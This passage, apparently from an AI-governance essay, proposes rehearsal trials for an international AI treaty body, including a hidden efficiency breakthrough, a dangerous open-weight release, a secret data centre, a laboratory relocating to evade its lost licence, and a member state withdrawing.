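During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants to find weaknesses in the draft. Negotiators of an AI treaty could rehearse decisions as well as inspections. The officials who would handle a real case should take part in their own roles, in real time, and some of the information they receive should be false.

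An efficiency breakthrough would test whether the body learns of dangerous discoveries. The organisers privately tell the player who heads a laboratory that a new method reaches the danger score with a fifth of the permitted compute. The laboratory gains a lead by staying silent. If inspectors learn of the method only at the next quarterly test, the draft needs a duty to report such discoveries and protection for employees who do. If the laboratory reports it, the organisers should measure how long the director takes to pause other runs that have become dangerous.

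In the scenario for a powerful open-weight release, a developer publishes a model on Friday evening, and on Sunday testers find that the model can help a novice attack a power grid. At 1,000 downloads an hour, 60,000 copies exist by Monday morning. The players need to find out whether the draft requires tests before release, and whether the staff know which hosting companies to call and how to get fixes to electricity companies over a weekend.

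The organisers should run the secret-project trial twice, with different players. Each time, one government reports a hidden data centre in another country but refuses to reveal its source. In one version the site is training a forbidden model, and in the other it is an ordinary commercial data centre. The treaty fails the test if the players take more than 90 days to stop the forbidden training, or if they punish the innocent country as severely as the guilty one.

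In the relocation trial, a laboratory loses its licence, copies its model overnight and rents 20,000 chips in a country outside the treaty. At full speed, it could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about six days. The home government may think the host should act, but the host has no law that applies. The players should look for someone who can stop the laboratory within those six days, such as a cloud company whose own government has joined the treaty.

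In the last trial, a newly elected government that pays 22% of the body's budget gives notice that it will leave. This is plausible, since American elections often disrupted long-term strategy in Intelligence Rising. The players should check whether the body can still pay its inspectors, whether its computers are in the departing country, and whether any decision needs that country's vote. To keep working, the body would need a year's financial reserve and a rule that ends a member's veto when that member gives notice. Without a veto, the departing country would need protection against new duties that the other members impose while it is still bound.
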